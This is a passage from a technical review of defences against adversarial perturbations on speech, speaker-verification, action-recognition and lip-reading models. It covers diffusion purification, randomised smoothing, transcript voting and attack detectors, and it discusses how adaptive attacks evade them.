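There are good reasons not to expect the same gains for transcription. A speaker recogniser gives one answer for a whole recording, which averaged nearly 12 seconds in the 251-speaker test. Evidence about the voice recurs throughout, so the recogniser can lose many frames and still identify the person. It also discounts differences between speech sounds, whereas a transcriber has to distinguish those sounds whoever is speaking.

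FeCo groups audio frames and averages each group. The version that worked best ignores time when grouping, so the three "a" sounds in "banana" could end up in one averaged frame. That hardly affects the evidence about who is speaking, but it destroys the order of the sounds. Chen and colleagues also tested a grouping method that respects time order. It would suit transcription better, though it would still shorten sounds whose length can matter.

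### Reordering frames and smoothing patches in video

Temporal shuffling, which is possible for video but not for still images, changes the order of the frames so that a perturbation no longer builds up consistently over time (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*). An action such as swimming may remain recognisable from shuffled frames. An attacker can get around shuffling by making the perturbation independent of frame order, most simply by putting the same pattern in every frame.

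Shuffling frames is poorly suited to lip-reading because recognising a word depends on the order of the mouth shapes. Lips close for only a few frames in a "p" or "b", and a shuffle over a longer stretch could move the closure to the wrong side of a vowel. Martinez and colleagues' lip-reading model lost more than half its accuracy when five frames were missing, so even mild temporal disruption can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that hasn't trained on it. Shuffling within very short windows would reduce accuracy less, but it would also disrupt the adversarial perturbation less.

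Other video and image defences look for visible patches. Local gradient smoothing finds regions with unusually sharp changes in brightness and softens them. PatchCleanser masks parts of the picture in two rounds and uses the resulting predictions to recover the correct label. PatchZero detects a patch and blanks it out, which can cause new errors if the detector is wrong. On a mouth crop, some of the sharpest edges belong to the lips and teeth, so softening or covering them could remove detail the model needs for lip-reading.

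Tang and colleagues attack action classifiers such as C3D and I3D by placing a small stylised logo on the video. They report that this black-box attack still works against three defences. The logo can greatly change the limited area it covers, so there is no particular reason to expect defences designed for faint noise over the whole picture to stop it.

Researchers who attacked word-level lip-reading models on LRW report that their perturbations got past well-known transformation defences. Their attack also succeeded more often when its loss used the network's raw scores instead of its softmax probabilities. One likely reason is that the slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$. For a word with a probability of 99.9%, that slope is about 0.001, so an attack on the probability has very little gradient to follow. An evaluator who used the probability-based loss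 could therefore mistake a stalled attack for an effective defence.

### How much lip detail can a defence remove?

Recorded speech is spread over many frequencies and usually survives a good deal of compression. Lip-reading models have much less information to work with. After cropping, the mouth region is 88 pixels wide, or 11 JPEG blocks, and some words differ only in a brief change around the lips or tongue.

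Smoothing can weaken the detail a lip-reading model needs as much as it weakens the perturbation. When lips are almost closed, the gap between them may be a dark line one pixel wide. Averaging over three pixels reduces that line's contrast to a third, and it reduces a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel by the same factor. An attacker can then switch to broader patterns that the filter preserves, while the gap between the lips remains faint. The defence may therefore reduce clean accuracy by more than it improves accuracy under attack.

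*The Lipreading Gap* finds that lip-reading models rely more on language patterns learned in training than on what they see. If so, blurring the video might lower accuracy on ordinary sentences less than the loss of detail suggests, because the model can guess likely words from context. Its remaining errors would tend to be plausible words, which readers of the transcript are less likely to notice. Weaker visual evidence might also make it easier for an attacker to change one plausible word to another, though this is conjecture.

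Compression or smoothing would probably reduce accuracy more on single words, names and codes, which offer less context than sentences. Average accuracy on common sentences could therefore hide most of the loss. A useful test would measure clean accuracy on pairs such as "spend" and "spent" at several strengths of compression or smoothing, then attack the same pairs using gradients computed through the transformation.

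## Reconstructing the input with a generative model

Purification rebuilds a clip before recognition, using a generative model trained on clean speech or video. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models. They have held up much better under attack than smoothing or MP3 compression, but some of the highest published figures come from tests where the attack evidently didn't work properly.

### Adding noise and removing it

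Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to clean clips and having a network predict the noise. A purifier then uses the trained network in two stages. It first mixes the submitted clip $\mathbf{x}_0$ with Gaussian noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$:

$$\mathbf{x}_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbf{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as the step $t$ rises, so a larger $t$ means more noise and less of the clip. In the second stage, the network estimates the noise and removes a little of it at a time until the clip looks clean. The recogniser receives only this reconstruction and needs no retraining.

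If a clean clip and its attacked version receive the same noise, they still differ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$, nearly the whole perturbation when $t$ is small. But this difference is small compared with the noise, so the noisy clip carries little information about which version it came from, and the network tends to rebuild something like its training data.

Suppose the noise variance added per step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 200 steps, and the recording's samples lie between −1 and 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 after one step, 0.024 after three and 0.074 after ten. A perturbation of 0.002 per sample is a fifth of the standard deviation after one step, while a perturbation of 0.016 is larger than the standard deviation after one step and two-thirds of it after three.

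### Choosing the noise level

A diffusion purifier must add enough noise to mask the adversarial perturbation, but not so much that it erases the word. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of too little and too much noise with AudioPure, an early diffusion purifier for sound. Their recogniser only had to identify a spoken digit. The table gives the recogniser's accuracy in per cent under ten steps of PGD aimed at the whole defended system.

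| L-infinity budget | No purifier | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 74 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 57 | 63 |

The best noise level rises with the attack budget, which a defender doesn't know in advance. With ten steps, accuracy is between 63% and 68% at every budget, so the purifier probably causes most of those errors, rather than the attack. Wu and colleagues used three steps by default, which lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 97%.

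This recogniser only had to tell ten digits apart, which is easy, so a full transcriber probably tolerates less noise. Consistent with this, diffusion purifiers added errors on clean speech when placed in front of Whisper in *TransferBreaker*, and also did so in the tests of Liao and colleagues. The attacks in both studies were not designed to get past the purifier, so it remains unknown how well diffusion purification protects full transcription against an attacker who knows about it.

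A purifier can also choose the noise level separately for each recording. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, did this for networks that distinguish real from synthetic speech. Their system purifies each recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes. If the change is large, which suggests an attack, the system purifies the original again with much more noise. Otherwise, it passes the original on unchanged.

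The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. For one detector under PGD, purifying every recording at the best single level gave an EER of 20.8%, and purifying every recording at the stronger level gave 24.4%. Applying the stronger level only to flagged recordings gave 9.3%. On unattacked recordings, the EERs were 1.9%, 6.3% and 2.3%, in the same order.

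### Do many denoising steps mislead the attacker?

To attack the whole system, an evaluator has to backpropagate through every denoising step. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one matrix per step. If each matrix halves it, six steps leave 1.6% of the gradient and a hundred leave about $10^{-30}$. Storing the intermediate results can also exhaust memory. These obstacles and the random noise make gradient masking a serious concern for diffusion purifiers.

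Wu and colleagues tested for this fairly thoroughly. They computed gradients through the purifier with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing every step. Accuracy fell from 89% after ten attack steps to 84% after 70, then stayed roughly level up to the maximum of 150 steps. Averaging gradients over more random draws made little difference. Accuracy was 86% under FAKEBOB, an attack that needs no gradients, so FAKEBOB did not expose a weakness that the white-box attack had missed.

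Under 100-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.002 and with an L2 budget, AudioPure kept 84% accuracy, while an adversarially trained recogniser kept 71% and 65% respectively. The adversarially trained model did better against FAKEBOB, at 92%. A version of AudioPure that purified spectrograms instead of waveforms kept 71% and 49% under the two PGD attacks.

Gradients are also less likely to vanish over AudioPure's default three denoising steps than over a hundred. However, the adjoint method only approximates the gradient. Three steps may be few enough to store and differentiate directly, which would be a stronger check.

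Kayhan and Yan's adaptive test is a weaker answer to the objection. It averaged over eight random draws per step but approximated the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Even so, the attack kept the shift in the detector's score just below the threshold, and the share of attacked recordings flagged fell from 93% to 33%. The EER rose to 25%, compared with 64% for the undefended detector and 17% for simple quantisation. Kayhan and Yan used only 20 attack steps on 120 fake recordings and acknowledge that more steps or draws could weaken the defence further.

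### A purifier for speaker verification

A speaker-verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a system to compare the contributions of the two stages of diffusion purification, adding noise and removing it. An attack designed without accounting for the purifier raised the system's equal error rate (EER) from 1.25% to 69.35%. One step of AudioPure, which uses both stages, reduced this to 3.85%, and adding the noise without removing it reduced it to 4.05%. The denoising stage therefore lowered the EER by only 0.2 percentage points, while making processing about eleven times slower.

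They therefore dropped denoising and trained a network, PnP, to predict helpful noise for each recording. The added noise combines the network's output $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x})$ with random noise:

$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{\text{PnP}}=\lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x})}{\|\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x})\|_2}+\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon},\qquad\lambda=0.7$$

Training optimizes the noise to keep both clean and attacked recordings close to the genuine speaker's voice in the verification network's representation. PnP-Diff mixes this noise with the recording using the diffusion formula above, while PnP-Gaussian simply adds it.

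In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the purifier's architecture and weights and computed gradients through the purifier and the verification network together. The next table gives the EER, with a 50-step MI-FGSM attack in both columns.

| Purifier | Attack ignores purifier | Attack includes purifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | – |
| Random noise only | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| AudioPure, one step | 3.9% | 10.4% |
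| PnP-Gaussian | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| PnP-Diff, noise level 1 | 4.5% | 11.2% |
| PnP-Diff, noise level 2 | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Random noise matched AudioPure against attacks that ignored the purifier, but did four times worse against adaptive attacks, which took it into account. The finding that noise provides most of the protection therefore holds only for attackers who ignore the purifier. AudioPure's denoising may remove more of an adaptive perturbation, or it may just make the gradient harder for the attacker to use.

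Bai and colleagues don't settle this, because they don't report averaging over several random draws at each step. MI-FGSM accumulates gradients from earlier steps, which provides some averaging if each step uses fresh noise, but an attack with many draws per step could raise all of these error rates. PnP-Diff has no denoising chain, so the objection about long chains doesn't apply to it.

These results are weak evidence about how well a transcriber would resist attack, because a transcriber needs parts of words that a speaker recogniser can do without. To adapt PnP for transcription, developers would have to train it to preserve the transcript instead.

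Bai and colleagues used Whisper to measure how much purification damaged the words. On clean audiobooks, Whisper's word error rate was 3.9% without purification, 3.2% with AudioPure and 3.1% with PnP-Diff at noise level 1, so light purification did no visible harm. PnP-Gaussian raised the rate to 6.6%. PnP-Diff is also fast, taking 0.14 seconds, including verification, for ten seconds of speech.

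### VideoPure and the problem of time

An image diffusion model can purify a video by treating each frame separately, but it may then fill in a detail differently from one frame to the next, which disturbs the motion that a video classifier relies on. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with purification by ModelScope, a diffusion model trained on video. Both used DiffPure, a procedure that adds random noise and removes it over many steps. With the image model, Guided Diffusion, the classifier was 86.1% accurate on clean videos and 31.7% accurate under an adaptive attack. With ModelScope, it was 94.1% and 72.3% accurate. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two models other than their handling of time.

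VideoPure also uses ModelScope, but replaces the random noise and adds further steps:

1. An encoder compresses each frame of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 28 by 28 positions with four numbers each.
2. ModelScope predicts the noise to add, and VideoPure applies the first frame's predicted noise to all frames. Using each frame's own prediction reconstructs the video so faithfully that much of the perturbation returns.
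3. The model removes the noise in six steps. At each step it also estimates the fully clean video:

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_0=\frac{\mathbf{z}_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

4. An optimisation step moves each estimate away from the encoded input, to disrupt the perturbation, while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion between them.
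5. The classifier labels all seven resulting videos, and the most common label wins.

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the compressed, noisy video and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_\theta$ the noise that the network predicts.

Jiang and colleagues tested two action classifiers, Non-local and SlowFast, on 101 videos from UCF-101 and 100 from Kinetics-400. They chose only videos that both classifiers recognised correctly without a defence. The perturbation budget was 4/255. Each cell in the next table gives VideoPure's accuracy in per cent, then DiffPure's with the same video diffusion model. TT is an attack that combines gradients from several rearranged versions of a video.

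| Attack | Non-local, UCF-101 | SlowFast, UCF-101 | Non-local, Kinetics | SlowFast, Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96, 94 | 98, 94 | 91, 98 | 93, 96 |
| PGD, grey-box | 94, 88 | 75, 88 | 90, 93 | 82, 87 |
| TT, grey-box | 55, 72 | 68, 79 | 61, 75 | 66, 72 |
| PGD, adaptive | 100, 72 | 90, 80 | 98, 79 | 91, 71 |
| TT, adaptive | 80, 62 | 85, 74 | 73, 65 | 82, 64 |
| PGD with averaging, adaptive | 97, 40 | 91, 53 | 98, 54 | 93, 44 |
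| PGD with DiffAttack, adaptive | 89, 65 | 63, 77 | 81, 66 | 71, 71 |

The grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. When computing gradients, the first three adaptive attacks treat the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. DiffAttack computes gradients through the diffusion steps in segments to save memory.

The black-box test took perturbations computed on one classifier, with a budget of 16/255, and applied them to the other. VideoPure raised average accuracy from 32.3% to 50.8%, slightly above DiffPure's 48.7%. On 30 videos under an adaptive version of AutoAttack, accuracy was 73.3% with VideoPure and 26.7% with DiffPure. One part of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours for a single video, which helps explain the small sample.

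### How much of VideoPure's robustness is real?

VideoPure's results under adaptive attack are not reliable evidence of its robustness. With VideoPure, Non-local's accuracy on UCF-101 was higher under adaptive PGD (100%) than on clean videos (96%), which points to a faulty attack. Adaptive PGD was also a weaker attack than grey-box PGD in all four columns. When Jiang and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255 for the same model and dataset, accuracy fell from 94% to 73% under grey-box PGD but stayed at 100% under adaptive PGD.

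The optimisation step seems to be the main cause. Adding it to a version without voting raised accuracy under adaptive PGD from 39.6% to 99.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean videos from 97.0% to 89.1% and under grey-box PGD from 94.1% to 85.1%. A step that removed more of the perturbation should have helped against grey-box PGD too. Jiang and colleagues designed the optimisation and voting partly to make the attacker's gradient harder to estimate. They present the attack's flat loss as evidence of success, but it can equally mean that the attack is broken.

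The DiffAttack results partly address the objection, because the attack was built for diffusion purifiers and was much stronger than the unchanged-input approximation in all four cases. Averaging adds little because VideoPure uses no random noise. A better adaptive attack would also differentiate through the optimisation step, combine the seven candidates in its loss and run for many more steps than the ten used for PGD.

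VideoPure may still be better than DiffPure. Under the most damaging attack in each column of the table, VideoPure keeps 55% to 66% accuracy and DiffPure keeps 40% to 54%. These figures are upper limits on robustness, and they are a better guide than the paper's averages across attacks, which rise when an attack fails.

VideoPure took 8.5 seconds per video on one graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for DiffPure. At that speed, VideoPure would need about 59 hours to purify the 25,000 test clips of LRW, although smaller mouth crops might take less time.

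### Could a purifier invent a mouth shape?

VideoPure's tests cover action recognition, so what follows for lip-reading is inference. A diffusion model that reconstructs a noisy clip implicitly weighs how well each possible clean clip fits it against how common such clips were in training:

$$p(\mathbf{x}_0\mid\mathbf{x}_t)\propto p(\mathbf{x}_t\mid\mathbf{x}_0)\,p(\mathbf{x}_0)$$

With little noise, the reconstruction depends mainly on how well it fits the noisy clip, so it stays close to the original. As the noise increases, many clean clips fit almost equally well, so the model relies more on what is common in its training data. If the noise hides a brief lip closure, the model could replace it with a smooth, natural-looking movement that belongs to another word.

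Several features of VideoPure could make this worse. Its compression would reduce an 88-pixel mouth crop to an 11-by-11 grid. The optimisation step pushes the result away from the input, and errors in the estimated motion might blur a closure that lasts two or three frames. ModelScope is also a general video model, so a purifier trained on close-ups of mouths might preserve such details better. But that purifier would also have learned which mouth movements are common, and could replace rare movements with common ones more convincingly.

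If the generative model produced a mouth shape that wasn't in the original video, the change would be hard to notice because the purified video would look normal. Researchers could test for this by purifying clean clips of "spend" and "spent" at several noise levels and checking whether the lip-reader confuses the two words more often than without purification.

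## Repeated and randomised runs of the same model

A defender can run the same recogniser several times on one recording, each time changing something such as the random noise added to the input, the part of the recording used, or the arithmetic precision. The system can then combine the outputs by vote, or reject the recording if they disagree. Voting under random noise provably protects a classifier against every attack up to a certain size, but that size is tiny for a lip-reading clip. Disagreement is a good sign of an ordinary targeted attack on speech, but attackers who include the detector in their optimisation have largely evaded it.

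### A vote with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the clip many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and outputs the most common answer:

$$g(\mathbf{x})=\arg\max_k\,P\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon})=k\big),\qquad\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each value. Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the top answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation can change the vote if its L2 norm is below

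$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It is 0 at $p=0.5$, about 1 at $p=0.84$ and 2.33 at $p=0.99$. $R$ is the certified radius. (If the runner-up's probability $q$ is known to be below $1-p$, the radius rises to $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$.)

The proof looks for the classifier that an attacker would most like to face. In that worst case, all the noisy copies with a wrong answer lie beyond a flat boundary, and the perturbation pushes the clip straight towards it. A perturbation of length $\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2$ then lowers the top answer's probability to

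$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.25 can lower the top class's probability under noise to 91%, one of length 0.5 to 63%, and one of length 0.58 to 50%, where the vote can change. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so gradient masking can't inflate the result and a stronger attack can't break the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues also showed that these probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

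### The certified radius of a mouth clip

Take an LRW clip with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ (64 grey levels out of 255), and a lip-reader that outputs the same word on 99% of noisy copies. The certified radius is $0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$. An attacker who spreads that length evenly over all 224,576 pixels can change each one by

$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{224{,}576}}\times255\approx0.3\text{ grey levels}$$

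Spread evenly over every pixel, a change at the certified radius is less than one grey level, the smallest step in 8-bit video. An attack that changes every pixel by 4 grey levels has an L2 norm of 7.4 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, about thirteen times the certified radius. Certifying against it at $p=0.99$ would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, which is too much for any lip-reader to recognise a word.

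The same radius covers much larger changes if they are concentrated in a few pixels. One pixel in one frame could change by 148 grey levels, or 100 pixels by about 15 each. The guarantee is therefore somewhat useful against changes to a few pixels but almost useless against a faint pattern over the whole clip. It doesn't cover a clip outside the radius, though the model may still be robust there because real networks are rarely as bad as the worst case in the proof.

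Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from a finite number of runs. If all $n$ runs give the same word, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. The next table applies this bound to the LRW example and shows the best result a given number of runs can produce.

| Runs, all with the same word | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius | Change per pixel if spread evenly |
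|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 | 0.2 grey levels |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 0.3 grey levels |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | 0.5 grey levels |

Cohen and colleagues ran their classifier 100,000 times per image on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, which took 110 seconds per image. With $\sigma=0.25$, the classifier was correct on 67% of clean images and correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. With $\sigma=1$, 12% of images were certified at a radius of 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44%.

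They had to train the classifier on noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't include noise that strong. They also point out that larger images tolerate more noise, so a mouth crop only 88 pixels wide would tolerate less. The 29 frames may help, since a network can average out noise over frames where the lips hardly move, but this would do little for a lip closure that lasts two or three frames.

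Predicting without certifying a radius takes much less computation. With 100 runs, the ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and reached 65% accuracy. It returned no prediction on 12% of images because the vote was too close, and this fell to 1% with 10,000 runs. Even inside the certified radius, an attacker can make the system repeatedly return no prediction by choosing a perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie.

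### Voting on transcripts

A vote among 500 words can work because noisy runs often produce the same word, but whole transcripts rarely match. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy runs on one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so the most common transcript was no better than one picked at random. Averaging the network's scores before decoding avoids this problem, but a few runs that the attack has affected strongly can have very large scores and dominate the average.

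ROVER, a 1997 method for combining the outputs of different recognisers, can also combine repeated runs of the same model by voting on each word. It takes one transcript as a base and aligns the others to it one by one, using the fewest possible word edits and each word's timing in the audio. It then picks the most frequent candidate at each position, where "no word" is also a candidate. For example, three runs on a GRID clip might give "place red at b 7 soon", "place bed at b 7 now" and "place red at p 7 now". No two transcripts match, but the word vote gives "place red at b 7 now", which none of the runs produced.

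Voting only partly offsets a recogniser's poor accuracy on noisy speech. DeepSpeech2, a CTC recogniser, had a word error rate of 9.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings and 63% with noise of $\sigma=0.02$. A ROVER vote over 16 runs lowered the error rate on noisy speech to 50%. After one extra epoch of training on noisy speech, that rate was 16% with a single run and 12% with the vote.

Olivier and Raj attacked the defended system adaptively on 100 recordings, averaging each gradient over 16 random draws. The table shows the word error rate (WER) under 50-step projected gradient descent (PGD) at three signal-to-noise ratios (lower ratios mean louder noise), and the ratio at which Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack brought the transcript close to the target sentence. WERs are capped at 100%.

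| DeepSpeech2 with | Clean | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 30 dB | PGD, 20 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 | 9% | 59% | 71% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Training on noise only | 13% | 46% | 63% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Noise in training and use, one run | 19% | 35% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB |
| The same with a vote over 16 runs | 14% | 34% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB |

The last two rows separate the effect of the noise from that of the vote. Voting lowered the WER on clean speech by five points but made almost no difference under attack. The protection came from adding noise and training the model to handle it, while voting corrected some of the errors that the noise caused on clean speech.

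The defence gives substantial protection against the targeted attack. The attacker needed a perturbation 19 dB louder, or about nine times the amplitude, and a listener would plainly hear it at the resulting signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB. But Olivier and Raj also claim robustness to all attacks with inaudible noise, and their PGD results don't support that. They regard noise as hard to perceive at ratios above 20 to 25 dB, yet the defended recogniser still got nearly half the words wrong at 30 dB. An attack with more steps or more random draws might do better.

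### Does the guarantee survive for transcripts?

A weaker form of the robustness guarantee for classifiers also holds for speech recognition. The proof for classifiers needs a fixed set of answers, and Olivier and Raj created one by asking whether each noisy run's transcript is within a WER of $k$ of a reference sentence $s$. If the answer is yes with probability $p$ above one half, it remains yes more than half the time under any perturbation with an L2 norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

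This bounds the damage to a transcript but doesn't guarantee that the words stay the same. With $k$ set to 20%, an attacker could still change one word in ten, and adding or removing a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The guarantee also applies to the transcript of a single noisy run, so it doesn't directly cover the sentence that ROVER assembles from 16 of them. The reference $s$ can itself be wrong, in which case the guarantee only keeps the output close to a wrong transcript.

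Olivier and Raj proved the result but didn't compute the radius for any recording, because a useful estimate of $p$ takes tens of thousands of runs per sentence. The radius would have been small anyway. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $p=0.99$, it is 0.023 across all 160,000 samples of a ten-second recording. They put the noise at that setting 10 to 14 dB below most recordings, so a perturbation of certified size would be about 55 to 59 dB below the speech. The PGD attacks in the table began at 35 dB, with an amplitude about ten times larger.

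### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

A detector can use disagreement between runs without working out which run is right. The temporal-dependency test in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) transcribes the first part of a recording, usually the first half, and compares the result with the opening of the full recording's transcript, cut to the same length. The comparison can use word error rate (WER), for instance.

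For one genuine recording, the full transcript was "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and transcribing only the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, the full transcript was "this is an adversarial example", but the first half alone gave "thes on adequate". The attacker optimised the perturbation for the complete recording, and the recogniser processes the recording in both directions, so removing the second half changed the computation that the perturbation relied on. The transcription of genuine words depends much less on sound several seconds later.

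Detection studies usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked clip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. When clips were cut at the halfway point, the test scored 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech against Carlini and Wagner's attack. A small recurrent network trained directly to distinguish attacked clips from genuine ones scored 0.712 and 0.645 on the same datasets.

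Yang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. Altering only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time. Attacking the two halves separately and joining them failed, because the joined recording was no longer transcribed as the attacker's sentence. Optimising the full and partial transcripts together was much more effective. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.607 when it used the same cut as the attacker, and to 0.518 when it also counted characters instead of words. It stayed at 0.957 when the detector cut at two-thirds but the attacker had prepared for a cut at one half. They concluded that a random cut point made the detector robust, but Tramèr and colleagues' re-evaluation later overturned this.

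The test needs enough speech on both sides of the cut, so Yang and colleagues left out one-second spoken commands. A one-word LRW clip would be just as unsuitable. The test might raise more false alarms on a sentence-level lip-reader than on a speech recogniser, because lip-readers rely heavily on likely word sequences, and a genuine transcript can change when the later words are missing. An audiovisual system could instead check whether sound and picture are synchronised, which doesn't require cutting the clip.

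### Reading uncertainty from a single run

Running a recogniser twice doubles the cost, and its output probabilities may already contain much of the same information. An attack that stops soon after it succeeds often leaves the attacker's tokens only slightly ahead of the alternatives. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, look for this uncertainty in the probabilities $p_t(i)$ that the recogniser assigns to each token $i$ at step $t$. One of their measures is the entropy:

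$$H_t=-\sum_i p_t(i)\log p_t(i)$$

Token probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 have an entropy of 1.18. The recogniser outputs the same token in both cases, so the transcript alone wouldn't show the difference.

DistriBlock uses six such measures: the entropy, the largest, smallest and median probability at each step, and two measures of how much the probabilities change from one step to the next. It takes the mean, median, maximum and minimum of each measure over the recording, which gives 24 scores. The simplest detector fits a normal curve to one score on genuine speech and flags recordings whose score would be unlikely under that curve. It needs no examples of attacks and adds about 20 milliseconds per recording.

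Across seven recognisers in four languages, with 100 clips each, this simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.989 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 0.953 for the temporal-dependency test. When Pizarro and colleagues set thresholds aiming for at most 1% false alarms, its accuracy averaged 91.6%, which means it missed roughly one targeted attack in six. It did worse against untargeted attacks, with an average AUROC of 0.866 for PGD and 0.597 for the search-based attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which changed few words and so was harder to detect.

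A detector that treats high entropy as evidence of an attack would be less reliable for lip-reading than for clear speech, because many words look alike and a lip-reading model is often uncertain even on genuine video.

The adaptive attack on DistriBlock started from recordings that already fooled the recogniser and ran 1,000 more steps, with an extra loss term that pulled the detector's score towards its average on genuine speech. The simple detector's accuracy fell to 45.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and that of a neural network using all 24 scores fell to 54.1%. The attacks also became far noisier. For a German wav2vec model, Pizarro and colleagues found that the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which is averaged over short frames, dropped from 20.6 dB to −12.1 dB, so the noise was much stronger than the speech.

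They used that noise against the attacker by adding a check that, like WaveGuard, compares the transcripts before and after filtering. It distinguished attacked from clean recordings with an average accuracy of 92% to 97%, depending on the version. The best three versions, used for comparison, were the simple detector, an ensemble of three and the neural network. But the attack did not account for the filter, so the result only shows how well the filter handles an attacker who knows only half of the defence.

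### Changing the precision of the arithmetic

Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), from Pizarro and colleagues in 2026, changes how the hardware rounds numbers inside the network without altering the recording. It switches between three standard formats. Near 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart in FP32 (32-bit), 0.001 apart in FP16 (16-bit) and 0.008 apart in BF16 (also 16-bit). An internal signal of 1.003 is therefore stored almost exactly in FP16 but rounds to 1 in BF16. These differences rarely matter for clear speech, but they can defeat a perturbation that only just produces the attacker's sentence.

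Pizarro and colleagues tested four architectures on English audiobooks: a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0, a recurrent encoder-decoder, a Transformer and Whisper. They trained each in all three formats, then repeated this for the first two architectures on German recordings from Common Voice, for a total of 18 models. They attacked 100 clips from each dataset, giving each clip its own target sentence and running 4,000 iterations. They also used the English clips to test a version of the attack that hides the noise under the speech.

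One use of PVP is to pick a format at random for each recording. This barely affected most models' accuracy on clean speech, though the WER of the recurrent model trained in FP16 rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. The protection was modest. The random choice matches the format the attacker prepared for one time in three, and across the twelve English models Carlini and Wagner's attack still produced its exact sentence 34% to 73% of the time. When the attack missed, the output was often still close to the attacker's sentence. For the CTC model trained in FP32, the two differed by a WER of only 10.9% on average.

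These robustness scores all compare the output with the attacker's sentence, so a high WER shows that the attack failed to produce that sentence, but not that the recogniser transcribed the speaker correctly. Liao and colleagues did compare the output with the speaker's actual words, and found that voting across precisions helped little against most of their attacks. An attacker who can submit a recording repeatedly also gets a new randomly chosen format each time. With three independent submissions, the chance of getting the right format at least once is 70%.

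The detector runs all $K=3$ formats and averages the WER between each pair of transcripts:

$$D(\mathbf{x})=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{WER}\big(f_i(\mathbf{x}),f_j(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

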